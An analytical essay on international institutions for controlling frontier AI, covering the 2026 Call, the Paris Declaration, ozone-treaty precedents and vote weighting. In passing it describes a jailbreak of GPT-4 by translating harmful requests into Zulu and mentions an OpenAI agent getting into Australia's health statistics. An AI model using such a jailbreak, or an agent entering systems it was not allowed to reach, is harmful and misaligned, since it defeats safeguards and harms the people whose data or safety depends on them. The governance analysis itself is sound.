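Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. In the published text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make a separate demand of each of three groups:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
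- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and consider creating an international institution. It would write common standards, "enable verification" and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

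The Call's demands would create tiers, though it never mentions them. Only a few countries have companies that would need to submit models for testing, but all 193 UN members would help decide on the institution.

The Call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined, as Hindustan Times (2026) points out. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews, but "enable verification" could mean anything from sending inspectors to publishing test methods. The power to convene states is also modest, since a meeting does not oblige any developer to stop. The institution would at least tell every member about a dangerous model, which the incident channel between Washington and Beijing does not require.

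At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. In late October, The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reported that nine more had signed, which would make 30. The United States and China had still not signed. Of the twelve states on the loose list of capability holders, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates signed at the launch. Of these four, only the Netherlands is also on the strict list.

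Støre and Stubb then held a virtual meeting on how to advance the initiative. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said afterwards that interested countries could start with a pilot for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as aviation authorities already do.

The Call also contributed to a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. The states include France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the Call at its launch, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories accept that each party's responsibility depends on its role. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training, and governments promise to protect whistleblowers.

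The Paris signatories set no shared risk limits, however, and the French group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The safety standards are those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

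### How the Montreal Protocol brought states in

The Montreal Protocol is the best-documented precedent for a tiered treaty. Governments adopted it in 1987 to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its 198 parties now include every UN member, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

The Montreal Protocol began with about two dozen signatories. It could take effect only after at least eleven parties ratified it, and those parties had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the substances it controlled. A similar clause for AI could be based on computing power. By the UN scientific panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so such a treaty could take effect without China but not without the United States.

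The ozone treaty gave poorer countries more time. The original text required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, while developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years longer. When the parties later agreed to end CFC use almost entirely, they chose 1996 for industrialized countries and 2010 for developing ones. The climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities rests on a similar idea, but the ozone treaty also set a numerical threshold for who could claim the lighter duty.

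China and India stayed out at first. Both expected demand for refrigerators to grow, and neither wanted to buy costlier chemicals to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties met in London and agreed to create a fund, with money from industrialized countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved billions of dollars in projects, and it helps pay for national ozone offices in more than 140 countries.

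Parties also restricted trade with non-parties, banning CFC imports from them in 1990 and later banning exports to them. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it was meeting the limits.

The London meeting also changed the voting rule for tighter cuts in chemicals that the treaty already covered. The parties first seek consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include majorities of both the developing and the industrialized countries voting. The change binds even the states that voted against it. Under the earlier rule, the two-thirds had to account for half of world consumption, which favoured the industrialized countries.

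The effects of the trade ban and the fund are hard to separate because the parties never had to use the ban against a large country for long. The dates suggest that the fund mattered most to China and India. The trade ban probably mattered more to exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. The ten-year delay made signing easier for many governments, but it had not been enough for China and India.

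The main producers wanted a treaty for their own reasons. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would repay the United States dozens of times over even if no other country acted, largely by preventing skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, was working on substitutes and came to favour international limits because purely American ones would have helped its foreign competitors. The fund and the trade ban could not have started the treaty, but they then brought in the other countries.

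### What AI could borrow from it

The trade measures have the clearest equivalent in AI, a ban on selling chips to non-parties. This ban would be harder to evade, because almost every leading AI chip comes from one Taiwanese company, while CFCs were simple to make and dozens of factories could have supplied a country that stayed out. It would also need US participation, since US export rules cover most of those chips.

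A fund for AI could pay for training, computing time and national offices like those for ozone. Its costs would be harder to define, because nobody can price a future model that a country agrees not to build. The ozone fund could compare the price of a factory that used CFCs with the price of one that did not.

The ozone treaty's later deadlines for developing countries would work badly for limits on AI training. Ozone damage is additive, so the world could tolerate some extra CFCs from those countries for ten years. If loss of control over AI depends on the least careful developer, a ten-year exemption from a training limit would let companies avoid the limit by moving to an exempt country. Poorer states rarely need that exemption, since they have no frontier developers to restrain. They are more likely to need extra time to build an inspectorate or a register of data centres, and a treaty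 could safely allow that.

Checking compliance would be harder too, because a secret training run leaves no trace in the air as banned chemicals do. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one such chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Both groups used air samples that any well-equipped laboratory could collect. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted.

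### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues, whose 2023 proposal drew on the aviation agency's audits, gave trade measures most of the work. Their International AI Organization would work in four steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for how a government regulates civilian AI.
2. The organization checks each state's laws and how well it enforces them.
3. A state that passes receives a certificate covering its whole jurisdiction.
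4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and can also refuse to export specialized chips to them.

Aviation shows that the last step can change a government's behaviour. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to the international standard. In January 2014 it downgraded India, which barred Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors, and the agency restored its rating in April 2015. A single government with a large market had judged whether India met an international standard. An AI organization would need to make that judgement itself, or powerful states could use it against rivals.

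The import ban has become less practical since 2023, more so than the rest of the plan. Companies could then have identified many goods whose makers did not use AI. Programmers and office workers have since adopted AI so widely that the ban could now cover nearly everything an uncertified state exports, and members would hesitate to impose it. A narrower ban on chips, rented computing power and access to models would be more credible. Certifying whole states is also coarse, because a careless company in a well-regulated country can operate until the next audit.

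Newer proposals are less detailed. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has suggested a global body for technological stability to help set rules and limits (Reporter.gr, *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek report on interviews in the *Wall Street Journal*). On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of hacking and to keep a registry of serious incidents (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The duties would fall on whoever develops or tests such systems, wherever they are. Neither proposal, as reported, specifies how votes would be divided among states.

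### A tiered body, step by step

The ozone treaty's voting rule, Trager's certificates and the thresholds in the Call could fit together in one body. The numbers below are illustrative.

All member states would meet every year, with one vote each. They would decide which dangers the rules must prevent and how much risk is acceptable, approve the budget, and elect most of the council. They might decide, for example, that no company may release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. Adopting such a standard would require two-thirds of all votes, including a majority of frontier states and a majority of the other states, a rule adapted from the ozone treaty. If all 193 UN members voted and ten of them hosted frontier developers, a proposal would need 129 votes, including at least six of the ten and 92 of the other 183. The United States and China could not block it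 alone, but they could with three more of the ten.

A council of 15 would turn these aims into tests, set the pass marks, and certify national regulators. The United States and China would have guaranteed seats, since no limit on frontier training works without them, and member states would elect the other 13 by region. Decisions would pass with ten votes, and no state would have a veto.

A state's duties would depend on what happens on its territory, so nobody would need to keep a list of frontier states. Each row of the table adds to the duties in the rows above it.

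| What happens on a state's territory | Duties that follow |
|---|---|
| Nothing above any threshold | Name a contact point, report serious AI incidents, stop smuggled chips |
| A data centre exceeds a set size | Record who rents large amounts of computing power, admit inspectors |
| A developer plans a training run above a computation threshold | License the run, require outside testing, make the developer protect the model's weights |
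| A model crosses a danger threshold in testing | Halt its release and further training until the council sets conditions |

Suppose a Brazilian company plans a large training run in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Brazil, which until then had only the lightest duties, must license the run, and the Emirates must admit inspectors. Outside evaluators test the finished model and find that it would help a novice make a pathogen. The halt begins automatically, and every member state learns of the finding, without the details that could help a criminal. The council then has 14 days to set conditions. If it cannot agree, the halt continues, so a government that wants the model released gains nothing by stalling.

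Brazil could appeal against the test result or the conditions, and so could any other member, including a neighbour like Paraguay that thought the conditions too loose. Most appeal systems mainly serve the party under restriction, but here most of the people at risk are outside Brazil. Five independent experts would decide within 30 days, and the halt would stay in force until they did. The full membership could overturn their ruling by the same double majority.

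An AI body would need a way to keep a single state from blocking the appointment of its experts. Each member of the World Trade Organization can veto new judges for its appeals body. The United States repeatedly did so, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new cases. An AI body could avoid this by choosing experts by lot from a list its members had already approved.

### If the council holds the real powers

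Critics could fairly argue that the annual vote would give members little power. The council would meet often, employ the technical staff and see the evidence first. It could interpret "substantial help" so loosely that the members' standard had little effect. The nuclear agency has a similar imbalance, since its General Conference can reject a budget but only the board can write one.

The ozone treaty is weaker evidence for universal voice than it appears. China and India won the fund before the new voting rule existed, by refusing to join, and their refusal was a serious threat because both could have made large amounts of CFCs. Paraguay can make no such threat over frontier AI, so states like it will have influence only if the founding text provides it.

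One design would let the council tighten a rule, such as a pass mark, immediately but require a vote of all members to relax one. Together with the right to appeal against lax conditions, this would let exposed states stop something the council wanted. It would not make those states cautious, and some might trade their votes for cheaper chips.

They would also need people who can interpret a test report, because a delegate who cannot tell whether a pass mark is lax has little idea how to vote. The signatories of the Call recognize this and ask for scientific expertise in every region. The national ozone offices are a good model.

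### If frontier states refuse

President Trump has told the UN that the United States will reject any globalist scheme to control AI. According to the Greek report, the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mainly use AI that others develop. Many analysts doubt that a standard-setting body could achieve much without Washington and Beijing. Under the double majority, the United States could lose a vote, since six of the other nine frontier states might vote against it.

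The body could soften this by borrowing an aviation rule. A government that does not apply one of the aviation agency's standards must notify the agency of the difference, and other governments can then decide whether to accept its aircraft. An American government could likewise openly decline an AI standard and risk losing its certificate. Allowing such exceptions would weaken a rule meant to prevent catastrophe, but it would keep the United States inside the system of reports and inspections.

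The dispute is also more about who sets the duties than about what they require. In the White House accord, six American companies had already promised monitoring and outside evaluation, which is much of what the Call's signatories want from companies. A president who calls that accord "morally binding" would find it awkward to argue that the duties are unreasonable, though he could still object that foreigners have no right to impose them.

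Countries that don't make a product can sometimes restrict it before the country that does. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and dozens of countries followed. The United States, where Boeing builds it, did not ground it until 13 March. Governments could also refuse to let an untested AI model into their markets. This would put pressure on companies that want foreign customers, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

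Some critics do not want to wait for a new institution. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch argues that a global agreement would take years, while the European Union and the United States could restrain the companies now by enforcing existing laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants executives to face prison and companies to face fines in the billions. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Stricter enforcement is worth having, but it depends on the American government, which rejects the institution, and it gives no voice to countries outside the EU and the United States.

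The ozone treaty started with the main producers and added other states later, whereas the Call has started without the main AI producers. Its signatories can still build the parts that don't need the United States or China, such as shared evaluation and the incident pilot that Wong proposed. Australia, a signatory, could have used the pilot to warn the others when an OpenAI agent got into its health statistics, but the signatories could not have made the American government explain how it happened.

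## Weighting votes by how much a state is affected

A tiered design gives states unequal duties but can still give them equal votes. If being affected entitles a state to a say, a state with more to lose might deserve a larger say. For AI, how much larger depends heavily on which harm the rule-making body counts.

### Power in proportion to stakes

*Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) argues for a proportionality principle, under which each person's power over a decision is proportional to her stake in it, rather than equal to everyone else's. Her stake is how much the decision affects her interests, regardless of how strongly she cares about the outcome. Under this principle, equal votes suit a national election because citizens have roughly equal stakes in it. People with no stake get no vote, so a town can decide its own affairs without asking the whole country.

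Supporters of weighting votes by stakes defend the principle on grounds of respect, autonomy and results. They argue that letting people with little at stake outvote people with a great deal at stake shows the second group too little respect. They also argue that people have more control over their own lives when they have more power over the decisions that concern them most.

The argument from results rests on a short theorem. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes according to their interests, a majority vote weighted by each voter's stake always picks the option with the highest total well-being. Suppose three people would each gain one unit of well-being from the release of an AI model, and two others would each lose four. With equal votes, release wins by three to two. With weighted votes, it loses by eight to three, which is the better outcome because release would leave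 the group five units worse off overall. The total can also give priority to the worst-off. If it adds up the square roots of each person's well-being, for example, a rise from 1 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 121.

They argue that people still need to vote once the stakes are known, because officials may know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option she prefers.

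The theorem requires a new set of weights for every pair of options, since a person may care a lot whether A or B wins but not mind whether B or C does. A fixed table of national votes can therefore only approximate the principle. A body that dealt with both jobs and pandemics would need at least two tables.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give no extra votes for technical expertise. An expert may know which policy will work, but this doesn't mean that she understands other people's interests or wants to advance them. She can still persuade voters. The same reasoning counts against reserving seats for technically advanced states, at least when the seats carry votes. Angell and Huseby also favour weighted votes, on grounds of personal autonomy, but they think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections.

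### The case for equal votes

The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members. Equal votes don't depend on measuring how much each state is affected, so nobody can manipulate the measurement to gain votes. They also protect small states, whose influence would otherwise shrink whenever larger ones grew. Treaties normally bind only the states that agree to them, and this applies to Barbados as much as to India.

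Governments, moreover, would cast the extra votes, and some of them neglect the people whose exposure would earn those votes.

Equal votes for states are very unequal for people, however, as the comparison of Tuvalu with India showed.

Mark Warren's chapter in Fung and Gray suggests a middle way between the two positions. He distinguishes equalities, such as the vote, which everyone holds equally, from equities, which grow with a person's essential interests. For example, only people with cancer are entitled to cancer treatment. By analogy, an exposed state could have the same single vote as other states but a stronger claim to money, technical help or a hearing.

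### How four existing bodies divide votes

The UN General Assembly gives each member state one vote and requires a two-thirds majority of those voting on important questions. The 129 least populous members, which together have roughly 8% of the world's people, could reach that majority.

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, started in 1991 as a World Bank pilot in which votes followed each country's share of the Bank's capital. Developing countries called for a more democratic system, and governments replaced the old one in 1994, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025).

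The GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) sets out the new rule, a double majority. The 32-member Council first seeks consensus. If it can't reach one, any member can demand a formal vote, and the proposal then needs the support of 60% of all participating countries and of countries that have given 60% of total contributions. Donors responsible for 45% of contributions can therefore block a project that every recipient country wants. A project that every donor wants also fails if more than 40% of participating countries vote against it.

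In practice the Council decides by consensus, according to GEF (2025), but its members bargain knowing how a vote would turn out. Contributions count cumulatively, so a donor that stops paying keeps the weight of its past contributions, although its share declines as others pay in.

One majority counts states and the other counts money, so neither measures exposure. Exposed countries have influence at the GEF because there are many of them. The GEF has 18 constituencies of recipient countries and 14 made up mainly of non-recipients (GEF, 2024).

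The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage comes closer to the proportionality principle. Governments agreed in 2022 to create it, to help vulnerable developing countries deal with harm from climate change. The UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage and guidance to the Fund* (2026) gives the composition of its 26-member board:

| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| Developed countries | 12 |
| Africa | 3 |
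| Asia-Pacific | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 |
| Small island developing states | 2 |
| Least developed countries | 2 |
| Other developing countries | 1 |

If consensus fails, a decision needs a four-fifths majority of the members voting, or 21 on a full board, so six members can block one. The four members with seats reserved for the islands and the least developed countries cannot do this alone, but exposed countries can also hold regional seats. A list of members published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, puts Barbados in a Latin American and Caribbean seat and Zambia, a least developed country, in an African one. Together with the four reserved members, those two would have the six votes needed to block a decision.

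The board controls how the fund spends its money, but it cannot make anyone contribute. Climate Funds Update (2026) reports that governments had pledged $817 million by February 2026, and cites research putting developing countries' needs at about $400 billion a year. The pledges would cover about 0.2% of one year's needs. In March 2025 the United States gave up its place on the board, and Australia took the seat. Exposed states with seats on an AI body would face the same limit, because they could outvote a frontier state but could not make it comply.

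The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, weights votes by economic size. Every member gets the same small number of basic votes, plus one vote for each 100,000 units of its quota, the sum it commits to the Fund. A formula guides the quotas:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term in the IMF's quota formula is the member's share of the world total. Openness reflects trade and other international payments, and variability reflects how much a country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate. Only variability resembles a measure of exposure, and it has a weight of 15%. Most governments subject to the IMF's loan conditions do not have large quotas.

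The weights have proved hard to change. *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* (Boston University, 2025) reports that emerging and developing economies, including China, produce 60% of world output but hold 40% of the IMF's votes, which were last realigned in 2010. It also notes that a new formula needs 85% of the votes, which gives the United States and Europe a veto. A 2023 agreement would enlarge the quotas without changing countries' shares, but the US Congress still had not approved it by spring 2026. Lawder and Shalal of Reuters report that some Republicans see it as a step towards giving China more influence.

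### What the weights would be for AI

Harm to jobs has the most detailed international figures of any AI harm. In *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*, IMF head Georgieva (2024) reported the fund's estimates that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries.

Exposed jobs will not necessarily be lost, and Georgieva expected roughly half of those in advanced economies to benefit. IMF slides put the share of jobs that are exposed and have little to gain from AI at 33% in advanced economies and 24% in emerging ones. That gap is narrower than the one for all exposed jobs, but the share is still higher in advanced economies. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in such occupations.

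A newer study of 135 countries by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank also finds exposure higher in advanced economies, according to eTrade for all, but warns that disruption may reach developing countries before the gains do. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* explains why. Workers in poorer countries whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while workers whom it could help often lack reliable internet access. Weights based on net losses would therefore favor poorer countries more than weights based on exposure.

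An engineered pandemic would probably reverse the order. Malawi has about one doctor for every 20,000 people and the United States has more than one for every 300, so the same disease would likely kill a larger share of Malawians. States are harder to rank for cyberattacks. Poorer states tend to have weaker defences, which would give them more votes, but richer states depend more on connected hospitals, banks and power grids.

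Human extinction would take everyone's life. If each life counts equally, votes follow population.

The table shows each state's percentage of world votes under five rules. In the last three columns, a state's weight is its population multiplied by the share of its people the harm would affect. The job figures are Georgieva's and assume that the same proportion of people work in every country. The pandemic column uses invented death rates of 1% in advanced economies (about 1.1 billion people), 2% in emerging economies (about 5.4 billion) and 4% in low-income countries (about 1.7 billion). The IMF counts Nigeria as low-income.

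| State | General Assembly | IMF | Exposed jobs | Pandemic deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Germany | 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| India | 0.5 | 2.6 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 17.9 |
| Nigeria | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Malawi | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Barbados | 0.5 | 0.05 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

The United States would have more than three times as many votes as Nigeria if the body counted jobs, but only a little more than a third as many if it counted pandemic deaths. Advanced economies together would hold 20% of the votes by jobs, 6% by pandemic deaths and 13% by population. They hold about 60% at the IMF, so most of them would have reason to prefer the IMF's rule to any version of proportionality.

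India's share of the votes hardly changes, because its exposure is close to the world average and its population is so large. Under the IMF's 85% threshold, India would have a veto whichever of the three harms the body counted. Barbados would have roughly one vote in 30,000 under any of them.

A voter with a very small weight can have no power at all. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a voter with one vote facing three others with two votes each. Any two of the others hold a majority of the seven votes, so the first voter never changes the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the problem shrinks in large electorates, but a council of fifteen states would be a small electorate.

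A body could instead weight each state by the average exposure of its people, regardless of population. If exposure were measured by jobs, Barbados would have the same weight as India, and the United States would have one and a half times as much. This would treat each person in a large state as having a smaller stake, which would violate the proportionality principle.

Weighting votes by the square root of population is a compromise. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, asked which weights would give every individual the same influence when each country sends one delegate. If voters' preferences are independent of one another, the weights should be proportional to the square root of population. India would then have about 70 times the weight of Barbados, compared with about 5,000 times under plain population. But when opinion divides along national lines,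 the fair weights quickly move towards plain population. Opinion on frontier AI probably divides that way to some extent, since the profits are concentrated in two countries.

### Who would measure exposure

The loss and damage fund shows that states can disagree even about which countries count as vulnerable. The fund is meant to help developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable", but its founding text does not say which ones those are. According to Climate Funds Update, developed countries wanted the fund to focus on a limited group, while developing countries wanted it to cover all of them. The board still has no general system for allocating money. At its eighth meeting it also failed to agree on a method for assessing the first requests, according to SLYCAN Trust's *Key Outcomes of the 8th meeting of the Board of the Fund*. It does reserve at least half of the first grants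 for small island and least developed states. Because the UN already lists these states, the board does not have to measure how vulnerable each one is, but the lists treat very different countries alike.

The ranking of places by damage can reverse depending on whether damage is measured in dollars or in people affected. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Loss and Damage Fund Board* (2024) reports that wildfires in Hawaii caused $6 billion of damage in 2023. In Malawi, a disaster affected two million people, a tenth of the population. Hawaii ranks higher by the first measure and Malawi by the second.

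The IMF has the most experience of turning national statistics into votes, and its staff compile and publish every member's figures. But its December 2025 update used data only up to 2023 (IMF 2025), and a two-year delay would matter far more for AI than it does for trade. Members and analysts also dispute what the formula should include. China scores 28 on reserves and the United States just over 1, although a country that issues the main reserve currency hardly needs to hold any (Atlantic Council 2024). The Atlantic Council also describes a proposal to count each member's carbon dioxide emissions since 1944, which would take votes away from the largest emitters. A similar penalty for states that host frontier developers would need to be justified by responsibility, because the proportionality principle is based only on stakes.

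Experts disagree about AI too. The ILO estimated in 2025 that generative AI exposes 34% of jobs in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones, a much higher ratio than Georgieva's 60% and 26%. Measures of weakness may be no more reliable. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness in 2019, and the country then recorded more than a million deaths from COVID-19.

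Governments would press for the formulas and counts that favored them. At an EU summit in 2007, Poland lobbied for votes based on the square root of population (Maaser and Napel 2009). This would have given Germany about one and a half times Poland's weight, rather than more than twice under plain population. Population counts can also be disputed when power depends on them. Nigeria has not held a census since 2006, and its states have long accused one another of inflating their totals, which help determine federal funding and seats in parliament.

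A government that exaggerated its exposure would sometimes harm itself. Advertising weak cyber defences invites attacks, and a finance minister who announced that AI threatened half the country's jobs could frighten investors. Exaggerating the weakness of public health carries less risk and might even attract aid. The incentive to remain exposed is a worse problem, since a state that improved its hospitals would lose votes.

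The chance of catastrophe is the hardest quantity to agree on. Suppose a limit on frontier training would reduce the probability of human extinction by one in a thousand. The expected number of lives saved would be 8.2 million, about 347,000 of them American. Lost profits would add something to the American stake, but population would still be roughly the right weight. A government that thinks the risk is zero would count only the profits and conclude that the United States and China should have most of the votes. The members would therefore have to settle their disagreement about the risk before the body could set the weights.

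Requiring a majority of states and a majority of the world's people would avoid most of these disputes. The Council of the European Union already uses such a rule, normally requiring 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. For extinction, proportionality implies weighting votes by population, and the count of states would protect small countries like Barbados. With the GEF's 60% thresholds, a rule would need support from 116 states representing about 4.9 billion people. China, India and the United States together have just over 39% of the world's people, so they would fall slightly short of a veto.

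### People who are not yet born

Decisions about frontier AI affect future generations, who cannot vote on them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive their principle from a more basic one, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. So they think that when people cannot represent themselves, trustees should hold their share of power.

If votes on extinction risks were weighted strictly by the number of people affected, trustees for future generations would outvote everyone alive today. At about 130 million births a year, some 130 billion people will be born over the next thousand years if humanity survives. Their trustees would hold 94% of the votes, leaving the rest to the 8.2 billion people alive now. No government would accept that, and nobody could check whether the trustees had voted as those future people would have wished.

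Philosophers disagree about whether future people have this claim. If humanity dies out, those 130 billion people will never live, and some deny that anyone can be harmed by not coming into existence. On that view, extinction affects only the living, but future people would still have a claim if a decision left them alive but worse off, as a lasting loss of human control might.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would entrust the interests of future generations to the whole electorate instead of appointing special trustees. They object that building institutions on the assumption that people without children don't care about the future would be insulting and might make it true. If all living people hold the trust equally, the weights in the table do not change.

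States could argue instead that they should hold the trust for their own descendants. Nigeria has about 7.5 million of the world's 132 million births a year, so its share for extinction would rise from 2.9% to nearly 6%, while the American share would fall from 4.2% to under 3%. However, birth rates change, and a government would gain voting weight for children it might not protect.

An advocate without a vote could represent people not yet born, which would avoid having to calculate how many votes they should get. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review how public bodies consider future people and make recommendations. The bodies must publish a response. An AI body could let a similar official see test results and demand a published response before the body relaxed a limit.

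## What each membership would mean for rules against catastrophic AI risk

Five rules recur in proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe: testing before release, a verified limit on frontier training, rapid notice of serious incidents, restrictions on releasing model weights, and emergency response with compensation for victims. The table compares how two bodies would probably handle them. One is limited to capability holders, meaning the United States, China and perhaps ten other states from the loose list. The other is a universal forum of 193 states with one vote each.

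| Rule | Who must obey for it to work | Who suffers if it fails | What capability holders would probably write | What a universal body would probably write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies that release frontier models, and their home governments | People everywhere, most of all where health services or cyber defences are weak | Shared test methods, with each government judging its own companies in private | A general duty to test, published results and money for testers in poorer countries, but no pass mark |
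| Limit on frontier training, with verification | The United States and China now, and more states as capability spreads | Everyone | No limit, or one that covers only what rivals can easily check | By consensus, a call for human control; by majority, possibly a strict ban that frontier states refuse to join |
| Rapid notice of serious incidents | Every state with a developer or a large data centre | States whose hospitals, banks or power grids are hit next | Confidential contact among the main powers | A duty to warn every state at risk, with uneven compliance |
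| Restrictions on releasing weights | Every developer near the frontier, since one release is enough | People everywhere | Protection against theft and foreign rivals, but no agreement on open releases | Wider access, with few restrictions |
| Emergency response and compensation | Rich states and companies, which would have to pay | Victims, above all in states that cannot afford to recover | Help for one another, with liability left to national law | A fund for developing countries, with little money |

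The last two columns are forecasts. Governments have signed or voted on AI texts that offer some guidance about testing, incidents and weights. The forecasts about training limits and compensation are based mostly on other technologies.

### Testing before release

The United States already has a version of this rule. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) reports that the Trump administration provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, with voluntary participation by companies and classified benchmarking. Secret testing can still protect people abroad if officials find a danger and the company removes it. But a government that wants its companies to beat foreign competitors has a reason to pass their models, and other countries cannot check the results.

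Wider membership could improve the tests. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by translating harmful requests into Zulu and other languages with little training data. South African testers would probably look for that weakness, which American and Chinese testers might overlook.

On publication, a mixed group has gone further than either kind of body. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, according to Government.nl. Two of the signatories, Sierra Leone and Bahrain, are on neither list of capability holders. The promise is voluntary, however. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, says that without regulators to follow up "it will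 never work", in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

### A limit on training

The most likely failure of a body made up only of the states that hold the capability is that its limits would leave out whatever is hard to check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a full ban needed inspections. The United States wanted about seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes each number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The three countries left underground tests out of the treaty and kept conducting them for more than 25 years.

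An AI agreement might cap training in large data centres, which satellites can detect, and ignore small clusters and research on more efficient methods. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on computing power would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Finke's scenario avoids this difficulty by assuming that leaders would come to fear AI about as much as leaders feared nuclear war in the 1960s. That assumption is reasonable for a government that has agreed to negotiate a limit, but neither the United States nor China has done so.

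In that scenario the NATO countries and China sign, which covers seven of the twelve states on the loose list. The other five are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, though Finke expects the signatories to press others to join. A member could withdraw with four months' notice, a third of the period in the Scher draft. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and members would want time to stay ahead of an outsider that had obtained enough chips.

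That reasoning suits states in the AI race. Bangladesh would get only four months' warning that the limit was collapsing, so a universal body would probably want more notice. Finke replies that governments are more likely to break the agreement, or never sign it, if they can't leave easily.

A universal body can write stricter rules than the states that hold the capability would. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its parties to possess, test or use them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Supporters argue that the treaty makes the weapons less respectable, but it has not led to the removal of any warheads. A ban on frontier training passed by majority vote could likewise fail to bind the states that hold the capability.

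### Notice of incidents

Universal bodies have their best record on warnings. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. In September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that requires a state to warn others if a nuclear accident might affect them, and it took effect in October. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the convention alongside the World Health Organization's health regulations and the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules on accident investigation.

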